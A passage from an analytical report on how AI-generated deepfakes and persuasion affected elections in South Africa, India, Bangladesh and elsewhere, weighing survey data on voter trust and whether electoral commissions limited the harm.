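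A fake confession also works differently from an argument, because it gives people false information about a person. In a small Dutch experiment by Tom Dobber and colleagues, published in 2021, a deepfake of a politician lowered participants' opinion of the politician but not of the party. This suggests a deepfake could matter more in a contest between individuals, such as Bogura-2 in Bangladesh, than under South Africa's national party lists.

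No published experiment of this kind appears to have tested AI persuasion on voters in Africa or South Asia. The samples came mostly from Britain and North America, and *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), which studied how people react to campaigns that use AI to contact them, also used American and British participants. Heinmaa and Schaible reported in 2024 that models handled Urdu badly, and effects could be weaker in such languages. Internet access also limits effects, because only about 45% of people in Bangladesh and Pakistan were online around the time of their elections, and DW notes that access is prohibitively expensive in many African countries. However, voters with weaker party loyalties than Americans might be easier to persuade.

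### What trust surveys can show

In the Voter Participation Survey run by South Africa's electoral commission, the share of voters who felt confident about recognising fake news fell from 62% in 2023 to 52% in 2025/26, according to allAfrica. Only 18% said they regularly checked election information before liking or sharing it.

The survey asked how confident people felt about recognising fakes but did not test them, so the 10-point fall does not show that they became worse at it. Less confident voters may be more careful. The fall also cannot be attributed to AI, since public warnings, ordinary disinformation or a wider loss of trust in politics could also have lowered confidence. The survey took place before the municipal vote of November 2026, so it provides no evidence about that campaign.

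Survey methods also affect the results. In the 2023 Ipsos survey, 75% of South Africans were confident that they could tell real news from fake, 13 points more than in the commission's survey that year. This gap is larger than the fall the commission recorded, but comparing the commission's own figures over time is fairer because it is more likely to have asked the same question in the same way.

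In the commission's survey, 71% of respondents relied on television for voting information and 38% on radio. Social media was a source for 23%, up from 8% in 2021. An AI-generated fake on TikTok would miss many of these voters unless broadcasters repeated it or relatives passed it on, but its potential audience has almost tripled in five years.

Trust in commissions was often low or falling before AI-generated content was common. In 2022, a year before the disputed recordings, Afrobarometer found that only 23% of Nigerians trusted INEC somewhat or a lot. In India, the Lokniti research programme found that the share of voters with a great deal of trust in the election commission fell from 51% in 2019 to 28% in spring 2024. AI-generated content made up less than 5% of the election falsehoods BOOM debunked that spring, so it is unlikely to explain much of the fall. Arguments over voting machines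 and the commission's independence are more plausible causes.

### Whether commissions deserve credit

The Munich Security Conference, an annual forum on international security, attributed the limited impact of AI in 2024 to several factors, including policy. There is little evidence from the countries covered here that electoral commissions helped limit that impact.

India's commission issued its first instructions on deepfakes on 6 May 2024, after two of the seven rounds of voting, and did not require labels until January 2025. Bangladesh's commission first barred deceptive AI use in its code of conduct in November 2025, nearly two years after an election in which AI made up 1.9% of misleading content. South Africa's commission had Real411 and an agreement with platforms well before its vote, and researchers there also found few AI incidents. AI content was scarce whether or not the commission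 had prepared, so conditions common to these countries explain the scarcity better. Good tools for local languages were rare or expensive in 2024, and simpler fakes made without AI were good enough for most purposes.

Deterrence is possible, because Indian content creators told interviewers that they avoided risky AI work for fear of arrest and prosecution, though these are matters for the police and courts, not electoral commissions. In South Africa, Heinmaa and Schaible credit Real411 and the platform agreement with improving transparency and oversight, but do not claim that they reduced the number of fakes. Real411 received only 289 complaints during the 2024 election period, so removing every post for which reviewers upheld a complaint would have made little difference to what voters saw.

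Commissions may deserve more credit for limiting harm indirectly, by earning public trust. CIVICUS compared Namibia, Ecuador, Singapore and Germany and concluded that media freedom, trust in electoral institutions and the strength of civil society affect the impact of deepfakes more than the technical quality of the fakes does. A commission that has run honest elections for years is more likely to be believed when it denies a fake. However, four countries are too few to separate these factors, and Bangladesh had a mild outcome in 2024 despite low trust in its commission and heavy restrictions on its press.

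Evidence from later elections is also inconclusive. AI's share of falsehoods in Bangladesh rose after the commission adopted its rule, but it might have risen further without the rule, because the tools had improved and the 2026 contest was much more competitive.

A commission could test whether one of its measures works by introducing it in some places before others. For example, South Africa's commission could send a short voice message about voting procedures to a random half of the country's more than 4,000 wards and compare turnout using its own records. If turnout typically varies between wards by about 10 percentage points, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about one point. A few survey questions in a sample of the same wards would show whether the message also reduced belief in false claims about the vote.
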